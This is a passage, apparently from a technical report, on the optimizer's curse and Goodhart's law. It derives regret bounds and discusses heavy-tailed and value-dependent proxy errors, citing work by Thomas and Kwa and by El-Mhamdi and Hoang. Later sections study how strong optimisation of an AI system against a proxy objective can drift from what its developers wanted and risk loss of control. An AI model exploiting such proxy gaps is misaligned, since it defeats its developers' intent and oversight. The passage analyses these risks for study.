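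At ρ = 0.5, the best equal division of 200 measurements is five readings on each of 40 candidates, which gives a final pick with an average true value of 1.71. The chooser can do better by taking one reading on each of 100 candidates and then ten more on each of the ten that scored highest. This raises the average to about 2.0 (own arithmetic), because the extra readings go to the candidates still likely to be chosen. Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, likewise find that choosing carefully which projects to re-evaluate can greatly raise a portfolio's value for the same total spending.

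Repeated readings help less if all the readings of one candidate share an error. Two referees who read the same misleading grant application will make some of the same mistakes, and averaging their marks won't remove them. If half of the error variance at ρ = 0.5 is common to all readings of the same candidate, two readings on each of 100 candidates yield 1.39, barely more than the 1.37 from one reading on each of 200. If the shared part exceeds about 56%, one reading on each of 200 is better. With half the variance shared, no number of readings can raise ρ above 0.63, so the chooser always loses at least 37% of the attainable gain (own arithmetic). A different kind of measurement, with different weaknesses, would help more than another repetition.

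### Mistakes in the prior

Yudkowsky objects that Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes the prior and noise estimates are correct. If either contains a large mistake somewhere, a wide enough search will tend to find it and select an option whose corrected score is too high. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly complains that the adjustment only produces new estimates with the same problem. This complaint holds only if the prior or noise estimates are wrong, which makes the corrected score another proxy with its own errors. Otherwise, the corrected scores are right on average even after selection.

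A mistaken prior adds to the regret only if it changes the ranking of the options. If all the scores are equally noisy, every normal prior gives the same ranking, so using the wrong one makes the forecast less accurate but doesn't add to the regret (own derivation).

Under unequal noise, mistakes in the prior can cause large regret, because the corrected value of a very noisy score is almost entirely the prior mean. In the example with ten actions, a prior mean of 10 instead of 0 gives the five bad actions corrected values around 9, close to those of the good ones. The chooser then takes a bad action about 63% of the time, and the expected regret is $19. With a prior mean of 20, the chooser almost always takes a bad action, and the expected regret is $30, worse than with no correction at all. Mistakes about the noise are just as harmful. If the prior mean is 0 but the chooser believes that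 the noisy scores have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 100, the chooser takes a bad action nearly nine times in ten (own arithmetic).

Ranking by raw scores still amounts to using a prior, one so spread out that even a wildly implausible score needs no correction. In this example, that assumption costs $27. The practical problem is where to find a better prior, a question Ben-Haim also raises about the remedy.

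Records of only the chosen options from past decisions give a misleading picture of how true values are distributed. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions in which the true values had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary regression on the selected options estimated the mean as 4.01 and the standard deviation as 0.61, because selection had favoured good options. A method that also used the scores of the rejected options gave 3.00 and 0.99. An organisation that wants to correct its future estimates should therefore keep the estimates for projects it turned down.

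The current scores can also supply a prior. In a puzzle that another reader posted under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, ten boxes contain gold coins. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine shows the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and these labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Their variance is about 71.5, of which the dice alone would account for 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for differences in the boxes' contents, so β is 0.07. The box labelled 60 has a corrected value of 49.4 (own arithmetic), just below the exact box, and the nine boxes each held 45 coins.

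Statisticians call such models hierarchical because they estimate the prior along with the individual values. In simulations based on empirical data, *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies* (Bowen, 2022) found that new Bayesian algorithms often outperformed the standard non-Bayesian methods. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. A chooser can learn the general spread of true values from a large set of scores, but learns little about one unusual option whose noise they have badly underestimated, and a wide search is especially likely to select such an option.

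Ben-Haim describes an alternative method that needs no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose score could be off by the largest multiple of its noise without the value falling below that minimum. With a minimum of $5 in the ten-action example, this margin is about 3.7 times the noise for the best-scored good action and 0.9 times for the best-scored bad action, so the method almost always picks a good action. With a minimum of $10, the margins are about 1.2 and 0.9, and the method often picks a bad action (own arithmetic). The method still requires the relative noise levels, and a chooser who believes the noisy scores are accurate will make mistakes with it too.

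## What can be guaranteed when the true values are unknown?

The Gaussian formula requires the distribution of the true values, which a chooser often doesn't know. Two weaker results don't need it. If no error exceeds ε in size, the regret is at most 2ε. If the errors are unbounded but average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected regret is at most σ√(2 ln n). Both results require their assumption about the errors to hold for every option the chooser could pick, including options unlike any tested so far.

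### Errors of limited size

Write b for the best option and c for the chosen one. Since V = U − X, the regret is

V_b − V_c = (U_b − U_c) + (X_c − X_b)

The first bracket cannot be positive, because the chosen option has the highest score. Therefore

regret ≤ X_c − X_b

If every error lies between −ε and ε, the right-hand side is at most 2ε. An employer whose test is never wrong by more than 3 points loses at most 6 points of true ability, however many people apply. The loss can come very close to 6. Suppose one applicant has a true ability of 80 and scores 77, while another has a true ability of 74.1 and scores 77.1. The employer hires the second and loses 5.9 points.

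The guarantee depends only on the range of the errors, so a test that overrates everyone by 10 to 16 points gives the same guarantee as one that is off by at most 3 points in either direction. If the best applicant is more than 2ε better than everyone else, the employer is certain to choose that applicant.

### Errors without a fixed limit

Normal errors can be arbitrarily large, so no guarantee can cover every single choice, but one can still cover the average. Take the true values as fixed and the errors as random. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call an error X sub-Gaussian if it averages zero and, for every number s,

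E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2)

A normal error with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. The condition implies that the error exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The bound then follows in six steps:

1. The regret is at most X_c − X_b, as before.
2. The error X_b averages zero, as in the proof of the optimizer's curse.
3. The error X_c is no larger than M, the largest of the n errors. The expected regret is therefore at most E[M].
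4. For any positive s, exp(sM) is one of the n terms exp(sX_i), so it is no larger than their sum. That sum averages at most n·exp(σ²s²/2).
5. By Jensen's inequality, exp(s·E[M]) is at most E[exp(sM)]. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/s + σ²s/2.
6. Setting s = √(2 ln n)/σ makes the two terms equal, and they add up to σ√(2 ln n).

Rigollet and Hütter prove the last three steps as a theorem about the maximum of n sub-Gaussian variables. The first three steps, which connect that theorem to regret, are this report's own derivation.

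The regret from a single choice can exceed the average. Rigollet and Hütter also show that M exceeds t with probability at most n·exp(−t²/2σ²), so with a thousand options the regret stays below about 8.2σ at least 99% of the time (own arithmetic).

### Where each assumption enters

None of the six steps requires the options' errors to be independent. Step 4 adds averages, which is valid however the errors are related, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the same maximum bound for dependent variables. Dependence can still change the actual regret. If the errors are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.75, three quarters of the error variance is shared by all the options and doesn't affect their ranking, so the bound halves. Opposite errors are worse than independent ones. With two options and normal errors, the larger error averages 0.56σ if the errors are independent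 and 0.80σ if one is always the negative of the other. The bound of 1.18σ covers both cases (own arithmetic).

Step 2 assumes that errors average zero. If the average error differs between options, the bound rises by the gap between the largest and smallest averages. The average must also be zero at every true value, because an error that depends on the true value can invalidate step 2 and as much as double the bound (own derivation).

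The sub-Gaussian condition is used at step 4, where it has to hold at s = √(2 ln n)/σ. This value increases with n, so the bound for a larger search depends on rarer errors. For the same reason, σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the proxy equals the true value except for a random flaw that adds ten points to one option in 10,000. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition, after subtracting the tiny average error, is about 2.33. With 100,000 candidates, the bound is then 11.2, and the actual regret is nearly 3. A chooser who used 0.1 instead would calculate a bound of 0.48, about a sixth of the actual regret (own arithmetic).

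An error that averages zero and stays between −ε and ε is sub-Gaussian with σ = ε, by Hoeffding's lemma, which Rigollet and Hütter prove. But the first three steps already show that the expected regret for such errors is at most ε, so the square-root bound is only worth using if the errors are also sub-Gaussian with a σ much smaller than ε.

This happens when the error is a sum of many small parts. Suppose an examiner marks 100 questions, and each mark is wrong by up to one point in either direction, with independent errors that average zero. The total could be wrong by 100 points, so the size limit alone allows an expected regret of 100 points. Because the errors are independent, the total error is sub-Gaussian with σ = 10, so the expected regret among a thousand candidates is at most about 37 points (own arithmetic).

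### Comparison with the Gaussian example

In the running example, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.75, the bound for a thousand candidates is 0.75 × 3.72 = 2.79. The actual regret is 0.65. The proof loses the difference in three places (own arithmetic):

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| The bound, σ√(2 ln n) | 2.79 |
| Largest of the 1,000 errors | 2.43 |
| Error of the chosen option | 1.46 |
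| Regret | 0.65 |

The first drop occurs because √(2 ln n) overstates e_n. The second is larger, because the option with the largest error is usually mediocre and doesn't rank first. The last drop, from 1.46 to 0.65, is the average gap between the top score and the best option's score. Step 1 treats this gap as zero.

Adding candidates doesn't close the gap between the bound and the regret, because their ratio falls only towards 3.75 as n grows. The bound is also close to useless as a forecast here, since a random pick would have an average regret of 3.24. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, the bound would be 3.72, more than a random pick's average regret, although choosing by the proxy would still achieve 71% of the attainable gain.

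### One good option among many worthless ones

No general bound on regret can be much smaller than σ√(2 ln n), because regret is about that large for some sets of true values. Suppose one option is worth v, the others are worth nothing, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The chooser misses the good option whenever the largest error among the others exceeds v plus the good option's own error.

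For independent normal errors, the average of the largest error divided by σ√(2 ln n) tends to 1 as n grows. *Matching calipers and the precision of index estimation* (2023) cites this result to show that the maximum bound is sharp. If the good option's value v is 1% less than σ√(2 ln n), then in a large enough pool some worthless option will almost always outscore it, and the chooser will lose v, which is 99% of the bound.

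"Large enough" means very large. With a thousand options and σ = 1, the bound is 3.72 and the regret is as follows (own arithmetic):

| Value of the good option | Chance of missing it | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 76% | 1.89 |
| 3.5 | 40% | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.03 |

The worst case is a value of about 2.5, where the regret is only half the bound. With a million options, the worst-case regret is 61% of the bound, and with 2 to the power of 10,000 options it is 97%.

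If the good option is equally likely to be any of the n, the one with the highest score is the most likely to be good, so choosing it is the best policy based on the scores alone (own derivation). To do better, the chooser would need extra information, such as a reason to expect the good option in a particular place.

In the Gaussian case a near miss costs little, but here second place is worth nothing.

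### From number of options to size of search

Large searches are easier to describe in bits than in numbers of options. There are n = 2^B strings of B bits, and substituting this into the bound gives

expected regret ≤ σ√(2B ln 2) ≈ 1.18·σ·√B

The bound is 3.7σ for 10 bits, or about a thousand options, and 118σ for 10,000 bits, or roughly 1,250 characters of plain text. Doubling the bound takes four times as many bits, which means raising the number of options to the fourth power.

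The relevant n is the number of options the search could have returned, not the number it scored individually. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky points out that gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, still selects implicitly from a vast space. Such a search may also stop before it reaches the highest score. The score shortfall then adds to the bound, because the first bracket in the regret equation can be positive (own derivation).

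With infinitely many options, the bound may fail. Rigollet and Hütter note that the maximum of independent normal errors eventually exceeds any number as more errors are added. But related options often have related errors. Suppose a foundation divides a fixed budget among 20 projects and has an unbiased estimate of the return per dollar on each. There are infinitely many ways to divide the money, but the error in the estimated return on any division is a weighted average of the 20 projects' errors. That average can't exceed the largest of the 20 errors, so the bound holds with n = 20 and equals 2.4σ (own arithmetic).

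### Is slow growth reassuring?

A writer on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, used this bound to question Yudkowsky's claim that a wider search magnifies the errors in a proxy. The writer argued that if the errors are Gaussian or sub-Gaussian, regret grows only like σ√(2 ln n), so it would not increase dramatically even if the search space grew exponentially with an AI system's intelligence. More intelligent systems might also build more accurate proxies, which could reduce regret.

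One commenter replied that the post had picked about the mildest case there is, and that regret which grows even under such tame errors is bad news. The proof only partly supports this. Errors of limited size are milder still, and for them the regret stops growing. But among errors without a limit, a small change in the tail matters enormously. Rigollet and Hütter's standard example of an error that isn't sub-Gaussian is the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. Its largest value grows in proportion to the number of bits, not to the square root (own arithmetic):

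| Options | Largest normal error, in standard deviations | Largest Laplace error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2^10,000 | about 118 | about 4,900 |

Nobody could distinguish these two kinds of error at the relevant extremes by testing a few thousand options. Heavy-tailed errors are even worse, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that they can cancel the whole gain from selection.

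The same commenter objected that errors compound over many steps. Someone who stands up and pivots slightly too fast is in a worse position for the next movement, and after a few more poor movements may fall and break a hip. The writer asked where the argument had assumed a single step. Strictly speaking, it hadn't, because a whole sequence of actions can count as one option if it receives one score. With k possible actions at each of T steps, there are k^T sequences. If each step adds an independent error of scale τ, the total error has scale τ√T and the bound is τT√(2 ln k), which grows in proportion to the number of steps (own derivation).

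The example of the fall is harder to accommodate, for two reasons. First, an early mistake makes later ones larger, so the error in the score of a whole sequence can grow much faster than √T. Second, if the person decides one movement at a time, the bound compares each movement only with the best one still available. Someone who is already falling can therefore have zero regret for the last movement and still be badly hurt.

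Another reply quoted AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's slogan that Goodhart "is about generalization, not approximation". On this view, the familiar real-world cases are extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops being even roughly right outside a certain region. The 2ε bound supports the slogan, since a large regret requires a large error in the chosen option or the best one, and a proxy that is close to the true value everywhere has no such error.

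In practice, the σ√(2 ln n) bound is most likely to fail in the way the slogan describes. A chooser can estimate σ only from options that someone has evaluated, but the proof assumes the same σ, and an average error of zero, for all the others. If the proxy overrates some unfamiliar kind of option by 50σ on average, that difference in bias must be added to the bound in full, however slowly √(2 ln n) grows. A wide search is likely to find such options because they score so well.

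If better systems have smaller errors, the regret could in principle stay constant as they search more widely, because halving σ offsets a fourfold increase in the number of bits. But Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI system's uncertainty about its formal target from the mismatch between that target and what its designers wanted. As the system learns more, the uncertainty shrinks, but the mismatch stays while the search continues to widen.

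In the discussion, the writer conceded that Gaussian error is a strong assumption and usually not the default, but still thought the result might be slightly good news. A proxy would need to be almost free of extreme errors, not all error, though even this weaker requirement may be unrealistic. The writer later added a correction at the top of the post, saying that the curse is bad after all but that it is still useful to understand exactly when.

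## When does stronger selection stop helping or do harm?

Stronger selection stops helping once a higher score mostly indicates a larger error. If the error is independent of the true value, the chosen option is at worst no better than a random pick. It can be far worse than a random pick when the error depends on the true value, even if the proxy is unbiased and correlates strongly with the true value.

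### A flaw in one candidate in 1,000

Take the earlier proxy that equals a standard normal true value except for a random ten-point mistake, but let the mistake affect one candidate in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The correlation ρ is then about 0.95. The chooser takes the best-scored of n candidates, with these average results (own arithmetic, as are all the figures for this example):

| Candidates n | Best true value | True value of the pick | Gaussian forecast for the same ρ |
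|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 | 3.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.24 | 4.64 |

With ten candidates, the pool almost never contains a flawed one, and the proxy does slightly better than the Gaussian formula predicts. With a thousand candidates, the pool contains no flawed one about 37% of the time, and the pick is then worth 3.24 on average. Another 37% of the time it contains exactly one, which is picked because of its ten extra points and is worth zero on average. The pick's average value peaks at about 2.29 near 140 candidates and falls to about 0.88 near 2,600.

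The value then recovers because a larger pool contains more flawed candidates to choose from. A pool of a million has about a thousand. They all have the same ten extra points, so their scores rank them perfectly. The chooser gets the best of that thousand and in effect discards the other 999,000 candidates.

This recovery depends on the mistakes being equal in size. If the extra points varied normally around ten with a standard deviation of 3, the size of the mistake would mostly determine which flawed candidate won. The highest-scoring candidate of a million would then be worth about 1.0 instead of 3.2.

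Someone who tried this proxy on pools of ten and a hundred would find the Gaussian forecast accurate to within about 5% and would have no warning of the fall. Such a fall can't happen if the error is independent of the true value and the logarithm of the error's probability density is concave, meaning that the density's proportional rate of decline never slows further out. Under those conditions, a higher score never lowers the expected true value (own derivation). Normal, uniform and Laplace errors all have log-concave densities. The one-in-1,000 mistake doesn't, because errors of five points never occur but errors of ten points do.

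### Why the tail of the error matters

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa study what happens in the limit as the chooser demands higher and higher scores. They prove the results in an appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) restate them as two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that the chooser accepts a random option with a score of at least t.

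Under the first theorem, the average true value of the accepted option returns to the average of the base distribution as t grows. It has three conditions:

1. V has a finite mean.
2. X is subexponential. This means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) tends to 2. A very high total then almost always comes from one huge error, not from two fairly large ones.
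3. V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero.

Log-normal errors and errors that follow a power law are both subexponential.

The proof compares how easily options of different value reach the threshold. An option worth v passes if its error exceeds t − v, so relative to an option worth zero its chance of passing is

Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t)

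The average value of the accepted options is the average of V·Q(V) divided by the average of Q(V). If Q were 1 for every option, selection would not change this average. For a power-law error with P(X > x) proportional to x⁻³ and a threshold of 100, an option worth 1 is only 3% more likely to pass than one worth zero. For a standard normal error, even with a threshold of 10, an option worth 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one worth zero (own arithmetic).

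Q is not close to 1 for options whose value is extreme, so the proof divides the options into four groups, using a boundary h that grows with t but much more slowly:

- Options worth less than −h are rare, and selection makes them rarer.
- Options worth between −h and h have Q close to 1, so they contribute their ordinary average.
- Options worth between h and t − h need a large value and a large error together. For subexponential errors, this combination is too rare to affect the average.
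- Options worth more than t − h can pass almost without help from the error. The third condition makes them rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t, so they contribute nothing in the limit even though each is worth about t or more.

The second theorem covers errors whose tail falls off faster than any exponential, meaning that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options then rises without limit as t grows. For any number c, options worth more than c + 1 need at least one point less of error to be accepted than options worth less than c. That point makes a larger difference as t grows, so among the accepted options, the ratio of those worth less than c to those worth more than c + 1 tends to zero. This happens for every c, so the average eventually passes any number.

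Bounded errors have no tail, and Thomas and Kwa count them as light-tailed. The second result therefore applies to the one-in-1,000 example, where the pick's value eventually rises without limit. That result does not rule out the earlier fall from 2.29 to 0.88.

### Between the two theorems

Exponential tails fall between the two theorems. Each extra point of error is less likely than the last by a constant factor, so a better option's advantage stops growing as the threshold rises. If the error in the running example were Laplace instead of normal, with the same standard deviation of 0.75, the pick's average true value would approach but never exceed 1.89 (own derivation). With normal error, it reaches 2.59 at a thousand candidates and keeps rising as candidates are added.

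The first theorem also doesn't cover errors with a slightly heavier tail than V, because they fail its third condition. Thomas and Kwa describe a case where V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution. An option with a very high score is then equally likely to owe it almost entirely to value or almost entirely to error. They add that if the same selection gets only half as far on V as on X, the value gained disappears in the limit.

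This depends on the kind of heavy tail. If the tails fall off roughly like exp(−√x), halving the scale of V satisfies the third condition. If both tails follow a power law with P(X > x) proportional to x^(−2.5), halving the scale only reduces the share of very high scores due to value from a half to about 15%. The options in that 15% are worth so much that the average true value still grows without limit (own derivation).

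### A true value with an upper limit

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study several of these cases in more detail. They begin with a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, where ε is again the ratio of noise to signal.

They call Goodhart's law "weak" when the correlation between score and value vanishes among the top options, and "strong" when it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead call it "weak" when the true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" when it falls to its minimum. A case where the true value rises and then returns to its average can therefore be strong by the first definition but only weak by the second.

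Theorem 1 covers exponential error. Once the threshold is at least 1, every option needs some positive error to pass. However large the error needed, the exponential errors that reach it exceed it by the same amount on average. The correlation between proxy and true value among the options kept is therefore exactly zero, and their average true value stays constant as the threshold rises further. The published constants are based on a variance of 1 for the true value, but the correct variance is 1/12. With that correction, for small ε, the average true value levels off at about 1 − 0.29ε, starting when the chooser keeps a fraction of about 0.29ε of the options.

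Theorem 3 replaces the exponential with a power law, whose density is proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum. Selection at first improves the true value, then undoes the improvement. At ρ = 0.95 and β = 3.5, the two kinds of error compare as follows (own arithmetic):

| Fraction kept | Average value with perfect measurement | With exponential error | With power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
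| 1% | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.841 |
| 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.687 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.533 |

With power-law error, the average value is highest when about 7% of the options are kept, at 0.928 compared with 0.5 for a random pick. Keeping only one option in 100,000 loses almost all of that gain. Under mild selection, the power-law proxy is the better of the two proxies, although both have the same correlation.

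The value falls because power-law errors overshoot by more when the required error is larger. An error known to exceed x exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average. With a threshold of 1.5 and β = 3.5, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 0.5 and, if it passes, exceeds the threshold by 0.33 on average, while a worthless option needs an error of at least 1.5 and exceeds the threshold by 1.0. The worthless options that pass therefore have higher scores on average, so raising the threshold favours them.

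Theorem 4 gives the size of this reversal for very accurate proxies, when the chooser keeps a fraction of the options comparable to ε. Among the options kept, the correlation between score and value can fall as low as −1/2, at β = 4. Under still stronger selection, the correlation returns to zero because score and value become unrelated.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal error. Their numerical calculations suggest that the true value rises, falls, and then rises to a new high, but they warn that the calculations may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. Even if the second rise is real, the average value must eventually return to 0.5 under Kwa and colleagues' theorem, because log-normal error is subexponential and the true value is bounded (own inference).

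### When value and error both follow power laws

In Theorem 5, the true value V has a density proportional to v^(−γ), so a larger exponent means a lighter tail. If γ is less than β, the true value has a heavier tail than the error, and its correlation with the score approaches 1 as selection becomes stronger. A few options are so much better than the rest that errors hardly affect the ranking at the top. In the Gaussian case, the correlation instead always approaches 0.

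El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative if γ is larger than β. Their formula gives a negative correlation only when γ exceeds β by more than 1, because otherwise the constant they describe as positive is zero or negative (own derivation). The corrected condition agrees with Thomas and Kwa's requirement that the tails differ by more than a factor of t.

When γ exceeds β by less than 1, the average and the typical outcome move in opposite directions as selection gets stronger. Take β = 4 and γ = 4.5. As the threshold m rises, the share of accepted options with a very high true value falls like 1/√m, but those options are worth about m each, so the average true value still grows like √m (own derivation). Someone who makes many selections and keeps the total therefore benefits from stronger selection, while someone who makes only one will probably get an ordinary option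 with a huge error.

### Does the correlation show when to stop?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction than ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of ρ = 0.9, this minimum would be about the top 49%, and at ρ = 0.99 it would be the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule fails in their own cases. In the Gaussian case, further selection always helps. For example, at ρ = 0.9, the top 49% have an average true value about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% about 2.4. In the power-law case in the table, the rule gives 33%, where the average value is 0.83. The average is highest at 7%, and it is slightly higher for the top 1% than for the top 33% (own arithmetic).

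When value and error both follow power laws, the rule is even less accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for β = 3.5, γ = 7 and ε = 1/256 shows harm only when the chooser keeps about one option in four million. They note this discrepancy and list whether stopping near ε is safe as an open question.

No other formula based on ρ alone could predict the turning point, because proxies with the same correlation can have very different ones. At ρ = 0.95, the Gaussian proxy has no turning point, the power-law proxy turns at the top 7%, and the proxy with a one-in-1,000 flaw turns at about the best of 140. The turning point depends separately on how often mistakes happen and how large they are, while the variance of the error combines the two.

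A more direct approach is to measure the true value V of some of the chosen options while gradually making selection stronger. In the one-in-1,000 example, a chooser who did this would see the average true value fall once the number of candidates passed about 140. This approach requires many selections, a way to eventually learn V, and mistakes that are tolerable.

### Why dependence can make selection worse than random

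If the true value V and the error X are independent, selecting on the score cannot make the average true value lower than that of a random pick. The appendix proves this by fixing the error at some number x. An option then passes the threshold t exactly when its true value exceeds t − x, and a minimum requirement on V cannot lower the average of V. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average. The same argument covers best-of-n if we fix all the errors and the other candidates' true values (own derivation).

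In Thomas and Kwa's title, "catastrophic" therefore means losing the whole gain from selection. How bad this is depends on the base distribution. A random choice may be acceptable among qualified job applicants but not among experimental drugs.

The argument fails if the error's distribution depends on the true value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which the true value follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Options with positive values have no error. An option with a negative value v has an error of v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal probability, so an option worth −3 scores either 9 or −15. The proxy is still unbiased, because the error averages zero at every true value.

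A score of at least 9 requires either a true value of at least 9 or a value of −3 or lower with a favourable coin flip. The second is about 200 times as likely. The effect of selection is as follows (own arithmetic):

| Minimum score | Fraction of options that pass | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.3% | −1.30 |
| 9 | 1.3% | −3.93 |

A random pick is worth zero on average. Mild selection does better, but strong selection does worse than a random pick, and the average value of the selected items falls without limit as the minimum score rises.

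The correlation in this example is only about 0.31, and the errors of the worst options are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in Theorem 6 that the problem can occur even when the variance of the error is limited at every true value. In their example, the true value V is at most zero, and −V is exponential. The error averages zero and has the same variance ε² at every true value. Its density follows a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − V), which is 5 for the best options and approaches 4 for the worst. Worse options therefore have errors with slightly heavier tails, and the average true value of the selected options falls to minus infinity in the limit of strong selection. This happens however small ε is, so it can happen with a correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

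The harm has no limit, but it grows extremely slowly as the selection threshold rises. Options that score above a high threshold m typically have a true value of roughly −√(ln m). Fewer than one option in 10²⁰ would score above a million, and those would on average be only two or three standard deviations worse than a random pick (own derivation). The theorem shows that no correlation, however high, can rule out unlimited harm, but not that a realistic amount of selection would cause much.

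Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the true value, and consider an exponentially distributed true value with a heavy-tailed error. A simple version shows how selection can then do harm even though the true value cannot fall below zero. Let the true value V have a mean of 1, and let the error of an option worth v exceed x with probability x^(−3−v) for x above 1. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about 1/(1 + ln m). This is 0.18 at m = 100, compared with 1 for a random pick, and it tends to zero, the lowest possible value, as m rises (own derivation).

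### A simulated recommender

A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such dependence could arise. An algorithm recommends items to a user, each represented by a number. The user starts with an intrinsic preference of 0.2, but each recommendation pulls the preference towards what the algorithm has already shown. After each item, the user says whether the next should be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts. The candidate algorithms differ only in the size of this adjustment.

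The true value is the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds. The proxy is the same total for a simulated user whose preference is ten times as resistant to change, so the designers have underestimated how addictive the content is.

Among 100,000 random algorithms, the correlation between proxy and true value was 0.8. The best algorithm had a true value of 56,539. The one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, less than 2% of the best. The Gaussian formula for this correlation predicts a loss of only a fifth of the attainable gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't report the average true value, so we can't tell whether choosing by proxy was worse here than choosing at random.

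Part of this result comes from how the simulation measures satisfaction. A recommendation that matches the user's preference exactly earns 100,000 points, one that misses by 0.01 earns about 9,000, and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100 (own arithmetic). One nearly exact match can therefore outweigh all the other rounds, and a small change in the user's behaviour can remove it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the example as a sign of the danger when an algorithm changes the people or conditions that determine its value. They say it is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

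### Do real proxies fail by region?

A reader's review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praises the mathematics but considers independent error implausible for most applications. The usual worry is extremal Goodhart, where a proxy fails outside the situations that led people to adopt it. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where most of them are inanimate copies. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one designed to manipulate the expert. In such cases the error depends on what kind of option the search has found, so it isn't random noise added to every option.

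Independent flaws made strong selection less useful in the one-in-1,000 example, but flaws concentrated among bad options can make it worse than choosing at random. Suppose the flawed candidates all come from an unfamiliar region where the average true value is −3 instead of zero. They still receive ten extra points, and the correlation is still 0.95. The best-scored of a hundred candidates is then worth 1.99 on average, the best of a thousand −0.53, and the best of 10,000 −1.50 (own arithmetic).

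Thomas and Kwa state much of this objection themselves. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, which would make the size of the error depend on the true value. Dependence can also help, for instance if the best plans come with formal proofs that are easy to check. They add that real optimisation methods do more than pick options above a threshold, and that U = V + X may be an unnatural way to divide up some problems.

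Kwa and colleagues likewise write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They warn that weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often are not. The coin-flip example shows that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest combining several proxies with independent errors. The average still has a tail as heavy as the worst proxy's, but a median can be much safer. If three proxies each independently give ten extra points to one candidate in 1,000, the median is wrong only when at least two do so for the same candidate, which happens for about three candidates in a million. The top scorer among a thousand candidates would then be worth 3.23 instead of 1.37 (own arithmetic). The median would not help if all three proxies made errors on the same candidates.

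### Is harm the default for AI systems?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these theorems to argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They reason that every training objective is a proxy, because nobody can write down exactly what the developers want, and that nobody can observe the tail of the proxy's error. Strong optimisation avoids harm, they write, only if the error has a thinner tail than the true value. They consider this unlikely because an AI system can go wrong in many ways that the proxy doesn't penalise. They therefore call harmful optimisation a "plausible default" and conclude that developers need to stop optimising before a breaking point they cannot locate in advance.

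The condition about tails is too strict. If V and X are independent, V has no upper limit, and X has a tail lighter than any exponential, then V rises without limit as selection gets stronger, whether its tail is lighter or heavier than X's. Even a heavy-tailed independent error only returns the true value to its average. It doesn't make an AI system act against what its developers wanted, which is the outcome that concerns Maier and colleagues.

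Their conclusion therefore requires error and value to be dependent. The argument about unpenalised failures can justify assuming this, since an optimiser may improve its score by sacrificing something the proxy leaves out. But the theorems on dependent error only give examples of what can happen, so they don't establish how common harmful dependence is. Not knowing which kind of error a proxy has is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful kind the most likely. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. They also model training as keeping the systems above a score threshold, a simplification that Thomas and Kwa warn about.

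The claim that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance has better support. In the one-in-1,000 example, neither a high correlation nor good results under mild selection would have revealed the breaking point. When mistakes are reversible, developers can find it by measuring the true value as selection becomes stronger. But Maier and colleagues are concerned about loss of control over AI systems, where the first serious mistake might be permanent.

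## What does limiting the strength of selection guarantee?

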